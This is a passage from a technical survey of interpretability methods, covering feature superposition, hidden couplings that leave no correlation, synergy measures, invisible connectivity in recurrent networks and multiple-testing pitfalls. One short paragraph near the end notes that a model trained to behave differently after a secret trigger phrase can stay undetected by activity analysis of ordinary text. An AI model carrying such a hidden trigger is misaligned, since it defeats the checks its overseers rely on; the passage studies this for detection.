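The overlap between two directions also does not show how often both features are active together, or how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between two features as

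$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the overlap of their directions, $\pi_{ij}$ the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ the average product of their activations on those inputs. An opposed pair of months has the largest possible overlap but very little effective interference, because $\pi_{ij}$ is only about 0.005. The measure leaves out what an active month subtracts from the sum for its absent opposite, which the rectifier has to remove. Costa and Tolooshams add that the sign of $I_{ij}$ alone does not show whether the interaction helps or harms the reconstruction.

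### Months, the Beatles and Roman numerals

To test real correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, ignoring word order and repetition. These "bags of words" gave them about 1.6 million training samples in which they knew every feature and every correlation.

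January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the month data form a circle when plotted on their first two principal components. An autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions learned directions for the months that also formed a circle. A linear decoder recovered the months from the compressed representation with an R² of 0.98, so separating them did not require the rectifier.

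Dot products are better evidence of how strong the couplings are than a circle in such a plot, which can appear even when the couplings are weak. Suppose each month's direction has a squared length of 0.9, and the dot product of two different months $k$ months apart is only $0.02\cos(30^\circ k)$. The first two principal components would still form a perfect circle, but switching on January would change the sum for February by less than 0.02. When Prieto and colleagues tracked the size of the dot products, the months became nearly perpendicular as the autoencoder grew, while the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped in an ordered pattern. The same dataset therefore produced couplings among the numerals but almost none among the months.

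Words related to the Beatles provide the clearest evidence that the network uses interference. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only active word, the autoencoder could barely reconstruct it. In real text, the R² for these words was above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the rectifier and a negative bias usually filtered out the interference and prevented a false positive.

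Words with related meanings formed distinct clusters in an autoencoder with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in an autoencoder with 800. As predicted, adding weight decay at 800 dimensions brought the clusters back. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, lay near related words. A word's position can therefore reflect which words it occurs with, even if the network has hardly learned to reconstruct it.

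Autoencoders only have to reproduce their input, so these results may not carry over to networks trained on other tasks. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is nearly the same task.

### The same correlation under a different task

A related experiment suggests the task matters a great deal. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025) trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. In one version the pieces of evidence occurred independently, in another they occurred in pairs from two different classes, and in a third all the classes followed a cyclic pattern like that of the months.

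Each condition included 45 pairs of networks that differed only in random seed. With independent evidence, the directions differed widely between seeds. With paired evidence, the directions of two paired classes became perpendicular, while the other angles still varied. The cyclic pattern produced nearly the same arrangement with every seed.

Features that occurred together moved apart here, whereas in the tight autoencoders they moved closer. Stevinson and colleagues explain that features often active together do the most harm when they interfere. The difference probably comes from the task. A network that has to rebuild two words that usually occur together can let each stand in for the other, but a network that has to decide which of two classes has more evidence must keep the evidence for each separate.

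Correlated parts of the data can also end up in separate directions in a transformer. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences from five hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the transformer saw only one of 432 possible tokens, which stood for the combination of symbols. Tracking every joint state of the processes would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would take only 10 in total.

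When the processes were independent, the transformer's activations settled into about 10 dimensions. In another version, each process depended on the symbols from earlier processes, so their states varied together. The tokens contained all the information that linked the processes, so the transformer could still track each one separately without losing accuracy, and it again represented each in its own perpendicular set of directions. Shai and colleagues also added dependencies that the tokens did not fully reveal. Tracking the processes separately then made predictions worse, but the transformer still learned to do this first and used more dimensions only later in training.

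The dependence between the processes remained in the model, since later predictions require it. But a researcher who looked for it in overlapping directions would not have found it.

### Reading the data back from the model

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a counterexample to the backward inference. They study word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often each pair of words occurs close together. They prove that if how often two months' names occur close together depends only on the time between those months, the months' vectors form a circle. They find similar circles in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one between musical chords that produces the circle of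 fifths.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the co-occurrences between months from statistics for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, in the right order. (They left May out of this analysis, presumably because the word has other meanings.)

The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year $t$ as a common cause, which makes word $i$ more frequent around its own season $t_i$:

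$$P(i\mid t) = P(i)\,\big[1 + g(t-t_i)\big].$$

If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1 + \tilde K(t_i - t_j)\big],$$

where $\tilde K$ depends only on the time between their seasons. The pattern therefore covers every pair of seasonal words. With thousands of such words, deleting the 144 entries for the months hardly changes the strongest patterns in the table. When the researchers kept only the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, the circle did not return.

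The geometry still came from correlations in the data, but not from correlations between the words that form the circle. Similar directions for "January" and "February" therefore don't prove that the two words occurred together in the training text.

Other structures require no correlation between the inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so neighbouring cities did not tend to occur together in the data. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe trained on some of the cities' vectors predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%.

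Here the structure comes from the answers the network had to give. Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether the geometry matches which inputs occur together. That works for their cities but may not for a language model. Karkada and colleagues found that US states have map-like embeddings because nearby states are mentioned together more often. But a language model also answers questions about places, so either origin could explain its map.

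### Two features that nearly always occur together

The forward inference is least reliable when two features are almost inseparable in the training data. Suppose that every training input contains both feature A and feature B, or neither, and that the correct output is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are absent. At least five rules fit these data perfectly:

| What the model has learned | Neither | Both | Only A | Only B | Interaction |
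|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Use B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average the two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Accept either | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Require both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows epistasis, with each output measured relative to the output for neither feature. The correlation between A and B is 1 in every row, but one feature's effect depends on the other only in the last two models.

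The training data contain only the first two kinds of input, so no amount of such data can distinguish the rules. Inputs with only A or only B distinguish all five rules. Testing the model on these inputs also avoids relying on an SAE, which can blend correlated features that the model keeps separate.

In practice, two features rarely match perfectly, but a few exceptions may not be enough to stop a model from relying on the wrong one. Suppose A and B are each 1 or −1, A always equals the correct answer, and B equals it on 98% of the training inputs. If the model outputs $(1-b)A + bB$, its average squared error is $0.02 \times (2b)^2 = 0.08b^2$, which is lowest at $b = 0$. But adding a penalty of 0.04 times the sum of the squared weights moves the best value of $b$ to 0.25, so the model relies partly on B even though B adds no information beyond A.

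A model may also prefer B because it is simpler. A well-known example is a chest X-ray classifier that detects pneumonia from a hospital's marker in the corner of the image instead of from the lungs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to explain how a simpler but less accurate solution can win. If its average loss is higher by $\Delta\ell$ and its local learning coefficient is lower by $\Delta\lambda$, then, ignoring smaller terms, it remains more probable as long as

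$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a loss difference of 0.001 and a coefficient difference of 5, the simpler solution is ahead until about 54,500 examples. The result applies to Bayesian inference, and ordinary training may behave differently.

### Experiments with a known correlation

In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the correlation between features and answers. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, an open model that takes images and text, on artificial images with features such as red or green objects and square or round shapes. In the main test, one feature reliably predicted the correct answer throughout. The other had a correlation of −0.8 with the correct answer during training but a positive correlation in the images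 the researchers later used to examine the model. They fine-tuned ten models for each of six pairs of features.

They tried to work out from these new images whether the second feature raised or lowered the model's score for an answer. One method correlated the feature with the model's outputs and was right in only 18% of the 60 cases. The other, which Janizek and colleagues developed, finds a direction in the model's activations that predicts the feature, then calculates how the score changes along this direction. It was right in 92% of cases. Both methods were right about the reliable feature at least 98% of the time.

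The first method's failure is easy to reproduce. Suppose a model's output is $A - 0.5B$, where $A$ and $B$ each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.8 in the new images. The covariance between the output and $B$ is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so $B$ appears to raise the output, although the model subtracts it. Correlated data can even make the outputs of two separately trained networks correlate, so a correlation between a feature and an output is weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

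The better method has limits too. In an earlier test with matching training and test data, it worked for six of eight pairs of features but failed for the two that concerned position in the image. It also has to learn each feature's direction from images in which the two features occur together, so the direction may partly represent the other feature. Mueller and colleagues found that strong correlations also impaired linear probes, which learn directions in a similar way.

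*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied the strength of the correlation. In an experiment with altered handwritten digits, a chosen share of the training images with a misleading property also had the property to predict. In the test images, this share was only 5%, so a model that relied on the misleading property would usually be wrong. Methods meant to prevent such reliance did not substantially outperform ordinary training when the training share was 85% or lower. At 95%, most of them improved the AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

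The paper interprets this as reliance that grows with the correlation. That is plausible, but a small gain can also mean that the methods failed to remove the reliance. Comparing the accuracy of ordinarily trained models on the reversed images across the shares would measure reliance more directly.

Testing a model on inputs that contain feature A without feature B shows which rule that particular model learned. If the training data never included such inputs, it did not determine how the model should respond to them, and a model from another training run might respond differently. Adding these inputs to the training data and retraining does not show which rule the original model learned, because the new model may learn a different one.

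### Does alignment require understanding how data shapes structure?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat confounded features as part of a larger problem in alignment, which they define as ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or on human preferences, change the data a model learns from and so affect its internal structure only indirectly. Two models can perform equally well in training but work differently inside, so they may behave differently in situations that no test covered. The researchers conclude that testing is not enough and that alignment requires understanding how data shapes internal structure and how that structure determines behaviour.

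They answer two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has advanced this far with little theory. They reply that technologies often need theory once people push them beyond familiar conditions. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures made the theory necessary, and nuclear power stations could not run safely without nuclear physics. These examples make the position plausible but do not show that AI will follow the same pattern.

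The second objection is that neural networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that SAEs have found interpretable features in large language models, and suggest that larger models may even be easier to understand. They concede that the degree of understanding that safety requires may still be out of reach.

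The experiments on superposition support the claim that data shapes internal structure, but they also show that the slogan "you are what you eat" is too simple. A theory that predicts a model's structure from its data would also have to account for the model's size, weight decay and task. Wang and Murfet's experiment with brackets was an early attempt at such predictions, and it only partly succeeded.

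## When does a coupling leave no correlation?

Researchers who see a correlation without a coupling may look for a link that does not exist, but a follow-up experiment will usually correct them. A coupling that leaves no correlation is easier to miss because they have no reason to run the experiment. The correlation can be absent when one unit's effect depends on another, when two influences cancel, or when the sample contains no input on which the coupling matters. Two networks can even have different connections while every neuron in one behaves exactly like its counterpart in the other.

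### Exclusive-or

Let A and B be independent fair coin flips, and let C be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether A is 0 or 1, C is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so knowing A does not help to predict C. The same is true of B and C. Every pair has zero correlation and zero mutual information, yet flipping A always flips C, and A and B together determine C.

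Information that several variables carry jointly and none carries alone is called synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose measuring it with partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

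Redundant information (Red) is available from either source alone, unique information (Un) from only one, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. The mutual information between $X_1$ and $Y$ is $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1$, and between $X_2$ and $Y$ it is $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$. The mutual information between both sources together and $Y$ is $\text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$. These are three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need an extra rule. A common one sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' individual mutual informations. For exclusive-or, both individual mutual informations are 0, so there is no redundant or unique information and the whole bit is synergy.

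The correlations vanish only because the coins are fair. If B is 1 on 70% of inputs, A and C correlate at −0.4. Changing the mix of inputs can therefore expose this kind of coupling.

Recording the units in between can also help. A network with rectifiers could compute exclusive-or as $C = h_1 - 2h_2$, where $h_1 = A + B$ and $h_2 = \max(0, A+B-1)$. The second hidden neuron correlates with A at 0.58 and with C at −0.58, so it links A to C. The first determines C but has no correlation with it. Mutual information would detect that relation. The coupling is hardest to find when researchers compare only distant units, such as SAE features several layers apart.

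### Influences that cancel

A coupling can also disappear from the data when one unit affects another by two routes. Let A have a variance of 1, and let

$$B = 0.8A + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.5B - 0.4A + \text{noise}.$$

A raises C by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit through B and lowers C by 0.4 per unit directly. The covariance between A and C is therefore 0, and if all the variables are normally distributed, A and C are independent.

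Ablating A alone would not reveal the link either, because C would keep exactly the same values. A researcher would have to change A while holding B fixed, or remove B, which would leave C equal to −0.4A plus noise. Recordings that include B do contain a clue, because the partial correlation between A and C given B is −0.24 when the noise gives B and C a variance of 1.

Methods that infer connections from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that two variables are independent only when the wiring makes them so. Cancellation and exclusive-or both violate this assumption. Researchers usually defend it by arguing that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. If the weight on B were 0.55 instead of 0.5, A and C would have a covariance of 0.04. But even this could go unnoticed, because distinguishing a correlation that small from chance takes about 2,500 independent samples.

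The defence is also weaker for trained networks because training adjusts all the weights together. Suppose that a unit should output $Y$, which is unrelated to A, but that it receives $Y$ only in the mixture $B = 0.8A + Y$. The best output is

$$C = B - 0.8A = Y.$$

The unit depends on A to remove A's contribution to B, and it succeeds when A and C no longer correlate. More generally, when a linear unit minimises the squared error, the remaining error $Y - C$ is uncorrelated with everything the unit reads. Hence

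$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,C) = \mathrm{Cov}(A,Y) = 0,$$

however large the weight on A is. Training can therefore favour cancellation whenever a unit receives a signal that the correct output should ignore. Interference between features in superposition gives networks many such signals.

In practice, the cancellation may be incomplete. If $Y$ has a variance of 0.36 and training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights on B and A shrink from 1 and −0.8 to 0.69 and −0.51. A and C then correlate at 0.12, which is small given A's weight of −0.51. It is unclear how often real networks contain pairs like this. Varying the weights instead of the inputs does not rule out the problem, since the losses on two inputs can have zero covariance even when they depend on the same weights.

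### Measuring dependence in groups

Several measures describe a whole group of variables at once. They use entropy, $H$, which is the uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1. Total correlation is the difference between the entropies of the variables taken separately and the entropy of the group:

$$TC = \sum_i H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

It is zero only if all the variables are independent. A companion measure, dual total correlation, subtracts from the group's entropy whatever is left of each variable once all the others are known:

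$$D = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_i H(X_i \mid \text{the others}).$$

S-information is the sum, $TC + D$, which equals the total of what each variable shares with all the others. O-information is the difference, $TC - D$. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Five groups of three variables show what each measure detects:

| Three variables | Total correlation | O-information | S-information |
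|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of one coin and an independent coin | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three copies of one coin | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Exclusive-or | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Two bits each, one copied and one from an exclusive-or | 3 | 0 | 6 |

S-information is the same for three copies and for exclusive-or, so a high value shows that the variables depend on each other but not how. O-information distinguishes these two cases but is zero in the last row, where redundancy and synergy cancel. Riedl and Rosas therefore describe O-information as a net balance.

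Searching for such groups quickly becomes impractical as group size increases. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 11 billion groups of six. Larger groups also require more data. If a researcher sorts each head's activity into ten levels, a pair has 100 possible combinations and a group of six has a million, and a sample of ordinary size would not contain most of that million.

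A full PID grows even faster, from 4 parts for two sources to 18 for three and more than 7 million for six. Riedl and Rosas call it intractable from six sources on. They list several ways around this, such as calculating only the parts of interest, decomposing small subsets and combining the results, or using a single summary such as O-information. Each makes the calculation easier but loses some detail.

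### Groups of neurons in a digit classifier

Kerby, White and Moon, in *Learning Local Higher-Order Interactions with Total Correlation*, avoid testing every group. Their method, local correlation explanation (Local CorEx), first sorts the inputs into clusters of similar examples. Within each cluster, it looks for a few hidden factors $Z$ that account for the dependence among the measured variables $X$, by minimising

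$$TC(X\mid Z) + TC(Z) + \text{penalty}.$$

The first term is the dependence that remains once the factors are known. The second keeps the factors independent of each other, and the penalty encourages each variable to belong to only one factor. Variables that share a lot of information with the same factor form a group. Kerby and colleagues report in an earlier version, *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024), that the running time is proportional to the number of factors, variables and samples, whereas the number of possible groups doubles with every added variable.

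They applied the method to a classifier of handwritten digits and divided the test images into 20 clusters. For a cluster that contained both 4s and 9s, they deleted the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer most strongly related to the first factor, a quarter of the layer. Accuracy fell sharply in that cluster and in two others with many 4s and 9s, while almost all the other clusters were relatively unaffected. Deleting 80 neurons in the second layer, 40% of it, had a similarly local effect. The first-layer neurons for the second factor were less specific, and deleting them also reduced accuracy in clusters that consisted almost entirely of 6s.

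These experiments show that the groups matter for particular digits, but the method would miss a plain exclusive-or. It assumes that the data are normally distributed, in which case total correlation depends only on the matrix $R$ of pairwise correlations:

$$TC = -\tfrac12 \log_2 \det R.$$

For exclusive-or, $R$ is the identity matrix, so its determinant is 1 and the formula gives 0 instead of the true value, 1 bit. The method therefore finds large groups of variables only through their pairwise correlations.

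Clustering the inputs could overcome this limitation, but only if the clusters happen to separate the values of B. In a cluster where B is always 0, C equals A, so their correlation is 1 instead of 0. In a cluster where B is always 1, C is the opposite of A, so the correlation is −1.

Kerby and colleagues tested Local CorEx on artificial data that mixed two populations, with 1,000 samples of each and entirely different groups of correlated variables. When the populations were easy to separate, Local CorEx scored 0.902 out of 1 for recovering the groups, compared with 0.604 for the same method without clustering. When the populations had the same average, clustering made almost no difference, with scores of 0.607 with it and 0.606 without it.

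### A planted three-way coupling

Tests on trained networks can't show how many couplings a method missed, because nobody knows the full list. Sánchez, Papamarkou and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics*, therefore simulated systems in which they had planted the coupling themselves. Their basic system had four units whose activity changed continuously. Unit 0 followed

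$$\frac{dz_0}{dt} = -z_0 + a\,z_3 + \beta\,z_1 z_2 + \text{noise},$$

where $a$ is an ordinary pairwise connection. Units 1 and 2 affected unit 0 directly only through their product, so the effect of each depended on the other. Setting $\beta$ to zero removed this coupling and left everything else in place.

The researchers ran 200 simulations without the coupling to find the usual range of each measure. They then counted how many of 40 new simulations fell outside that range. Most of the successful estimates used the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids assuming a normal distribution.

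| Measure | Detected at $\beta = 10$ | Detected at $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise mutual information | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| S-information | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| O-information | not listed here | 23 of 40 |

Estimates that assumed a normal distribution detected the coupling in at most 11 of 40 simulations. Sánchez and colleagues point out that if two sources are normally distributed around zero, each has zero covariance with their product. At $\beta = 20$, the coupling's contribution to unit 0 was about as large as the noise and more than four times that of the pairwise connection. Below $\beta = 2$, no measure's detection rate was much higher than its false-alarm rate, which was 5 in 40 for the distance-based estimates.

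Pairwise mutual information probably did so well because a product creates more dependence between pairs of units than exclusive-or. When $z_1$ is far from zero, $z_1 z_2$ varies more widely, so the magnitude of $z_1$ helps to predict how far $z_0$ will be from its average. A pairwise measure can therefore detect some three-unit couplings, provided it can detect nonlinear relations.

Finding the coupled units was harder than detecting that something had changed. With four units there are four possible groups of three, and ranking them by S-information put the right one first in 93% of simulations. With 16 units there are 560 groups, and the success rate fell to 20%. Combining S-information with O-information raised this to 45%. In the four-unit system, the best method for identifying which two units acted on which third was right in 55% of simulations.

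For couplings among five units, the measures almost always detected the change once the researchers scaled the coupling to a comparable strength, but no method ever ranked the right group first.

Even these results depended on favourable conditions. The researchers recorded every unit and could compare each system with a version that lacked only the planted coupling. A trained network has no such version, so its normal range would be much harder to establish.

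### Synergy in language models

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between pairs of attention heads in several open language models. They had each model write 100-token responses to prompts on grammar, arithmetic, common sense and other subjects. At every token, they reduced each head's output vector to its length. They then measured how much information each pair's current activity gives about its activity at the next token, and separated persistent synergy from persistent redundancy. Finally, they ranked the heads by how far synergy outweighed redundancy in their pairs.

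Heads in the middle layers ranked highest, and those in the early and late layers ranked lowest. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Ablating heads in order of rank changed the models' predictions more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the top-ranked quarter of heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

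In another experiment, the researchers trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the most synergistic half worked better than training a random half or the most redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, it made no significant difference which half they trained.

The high-ranking heads clearly matter, but this does not show that they work together. They are concentrated in the middle layers, which may be important for other reasons. Comparing them with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

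The measure can also show synergy between unrelated heads. Suppose that two heads are independent and each keeps its own bit from one token to the next. Their present activity then carries two bits about their future, one from each head. The rule that sets redundancy to the smaller of the two heads' contributions gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. In the finer decomposition that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use, the same rule gives two bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. Heads with steady, independent activity could therefore rank near the top.

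A simple check would be to pair one head's activity in one response with another head's activity in a different response. This would keep how steady each head is but remove any relation between them, so any remaining synergy would be an artefact.

The study also considers only two heads at a time and leaves out the MLP layers. Reducing each output to its length discards its direction, so two heads could interact through the content of their outputs without being detected. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest measuring synergy at individual tokens to find where several heads jointly affect the output.

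### Different connections with identical activity

All the couplings so far leave some trace in the joint activity of the right units. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, describe differences in connectivity that need not leave any. They studied recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back on each other over time. In the simplest version, the activity $h$ of $N$ neurons follows

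$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \frac{1}{N}\,u\,(v^\top h) + m\,x(t), \qquad y = \frac{1}{N}\,z^\top h.$$

The input $x$ enters along the vector $m$. The network's activity along $v$ feeds back along $u$, so the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ has strength $u_i v_j / N$. The output $y$ is read from the activity along $z$.

If the activity starts at zero, it can only ever be a combination of $m$ and $u$:

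$$h(t) = \kappa_m(t)\,m + \kappa_u(t)\,u.$$

The output therefore depends on only four numbers, the overlaps of $z$ and $v$ with $m$ and $u$. Ger and Barak show that learning by gradient descent depends on six more, which are the overlap between $m$ and $u$, the overlap between $z$ and $v$, and the squared lengths of the four vectors.

The researchers built two networks that shared the first four numbers but differed in some of the other six. The coordinates $\kappa_m$ and $\kappa_u$ and the output were the same in both networks, even with noise added to the input. When the researchers trained both networks on the same task, the outputs diverged, and only one network's loss went through a plateau.

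In this pair, recordings of individual neurons could still have revealed a difference. The networks differed in the length of $u$ and its overlap with $m$, so the same coordinates produced different activity in the neurons.

A stricter example keeps $m$ and $u$ the same and adds to $v$ a vector perpendicular to $m$, $u$ and $z$. Many connections between individual neurons change, but $v^\top h$ does not, because the activity has no component along the added vector. Every neuron therefore has exactly the same activity for every input. No analysis of activity alone could tell the two networks apart, however much data it used and however large the groups it examined. Exact duplicates create the same ambiguity, since a unit could depend on either of two equal signals.

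Further training would reveal the difference. If all four vectors have a squared length of 1, $m$ does not overlap with $u$, and $z$ does not overlap with $v$, then the overlap between $v$ and $m$ changes at a rate proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. If the added vector raises the squared length of $v$ to 5, the rate becomes proportional to $1 + 5 = 6$, so the overlap initially changes three times as fast.

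Besides training, a researcher can find the difference in an artificial network by reading the weights, or by disturbing individual neurons so that the activity leaves the plane of $m$ and $u$. Noise in the input cannot move the activity out of this plane because it enters along $m$.

The hidden differences can also preserve a network's history. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks with identical starting points. The two networks in each pair first learned different tasks and then the same one. Even after small amounts of noise were added to the ten numbers, a classifier could use the numbers that do not affect the output to identify which task a network had learned first. Its accuracy was no better than chance when it used the numbers that do affect the output. The simulations used equations for the ten numbers instead of full networks, and the equations assume very large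 networks with normally distributed weights. They do not show whether language models store their training history in a similar way.

### Inputs that the sample leaves out

Even a coupling with a strong effect on activity is invisible if no input in the sample triggers it. Suppose that

$$C = \max(0,\ A - 10B),$$

where A is between 0 and 5 and B is either 0 or 1. If B is 0 on every sampled input, C always equals A, and B has no variation that could correlate with anything. The data suggest that C simply copies A. Yet as soon as B becomes 1, it switches C off completely.

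Large samples can miss rare features. If B is active on one token in 100,000, independently of the other tokens, a sample of 20,000 tokens has an 82% chance of containing no example. It takes about 300,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and one example is not enough to estimate a correlation. Combinations of features are rarer. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 1,000 occur together on one in a million, so a 95% chance of seeing them together at least once requires about 3 million tokens.

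The missing inputs can be the ones that matter most. In Wang and Murfet's bracket models, for example, only the omitted strings could distinguish counting brackets from checking their nesting. Backup components that act only after an ablation are a related case, because no input to the intact network would reveal what they do.

A larger sample helps only if it comes from a source that contains the relevant inputs. If someone has trained a language model to behave differently after a secret phrase, ordinary text may never include that phrase, so the units that respond to it could stay inactive through billions of tokens.

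## How can a suspected dependency be tested?

A set of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs. If no pair were related and a researcher tested every one at the usual 5% threshold, about 25,000 would still look significant. Chance is therefore the first explanation to rule out, and the easiest. The inputs and the architecture are next, because they can make two neurons correlate without any learned relation between them. After these checks, only an intervention can show whether one neuron affects the other.

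### Ruling out chance

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no relation. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about one in ten million. With 10,000 independent observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.053 to pass, compared with 0.020 without the correction. The correction keeps the probability of even one false finding to at most 5%.

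The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among the pairs that a researcher reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank $k$ that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the share of false findings the researcher will accept. Every pair up to that rank counts as a finding. If 5,000 pairs pass at $q = 0.05$, the cut-off is a p-value of 0.0005, which about 250 of 499,500 unrelated pairs would reach by chance. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence, but pairs that share a neuron are not independent, so it is only approximate here.

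Picking the strongest correlations exaggerates them. With 100 independent observations, the strongest correlation among 499,500 unrelated pairs would typically be around 0.45, but on new data the same pair's correlation would be near zero. Researchers can therefore choose pairs using one set of texts and measure them again on another. If they retest 1,000 pairs, about 50 unrelated ones could pass a 5% test by chance, so the second round also needs a correction for multiple testing, but only for 1,000 tests.

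All of these calculations assume independent observations, and tokens from one text are not independent. Suppose that a researcher has 100 texts of 1,000 tokens each, and that a neuron's activations on any two tokens of the same text correlate at 0.2 because the topic stays the same. For two unrelated neurons of this kind, the variance of the measured correlation is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

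$$1 + 999 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \approx 41.$$

The 100,000 tokens then provide only as much information as about 2,400 independent ones. Treating the tokens as independent would make about three quarters of unrelated pairs appear significant, instead of 5%.

The remedy is to treat each text as the unit of analysis. A researcher can pair neuron A's activations on one text with neuron B's activations on another, and repeat this for many random pairings to see how strong the correlations get. This keeps the way each neuron's activity drifts within a text but breaks the link between the two neurons. Held-out data should also consist of whole texts, since a random split of tokens would put parts of the same text on both sides of the split.

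These tests are easy to pass. With a million independent observations, a correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 5% level, and most pairs of components in a trained network are probably correlated at least that strongly because they share an input.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using analysis methods that were standard at the time, they found places in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the methods did not correct for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and that it is harder to fix there.

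Its simplest example uses BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. Some principal components of the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these findings, but it does not explain why a simple classifier trained on the same activations also beat guessing. The classifier can do this because random layers scramble information about the words without destroying it, and words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment.

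The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. Estimation error comes from limited data and missing corrections. Misspecification means that no explanation of the chosen type fits, as when someone describes exclusive-or with pairwise correlations. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with a unit that could depend on either of two exact duplicates. In the fourth, a researcher claims something other than what they measured, such as reporting an influence when they measured a correlation. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these, because researchers can reduce it only by running different tests on the network or allowing fewer kinds of explanation, not by improving their statistics.

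For the mismatch, it recommends comparing the trained network with null models, which keep much of the network but lack the structure in question. A researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ null models and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as high as the real network}}{B+1}.$$

Classifiers trained on each layer of BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already present in the input.

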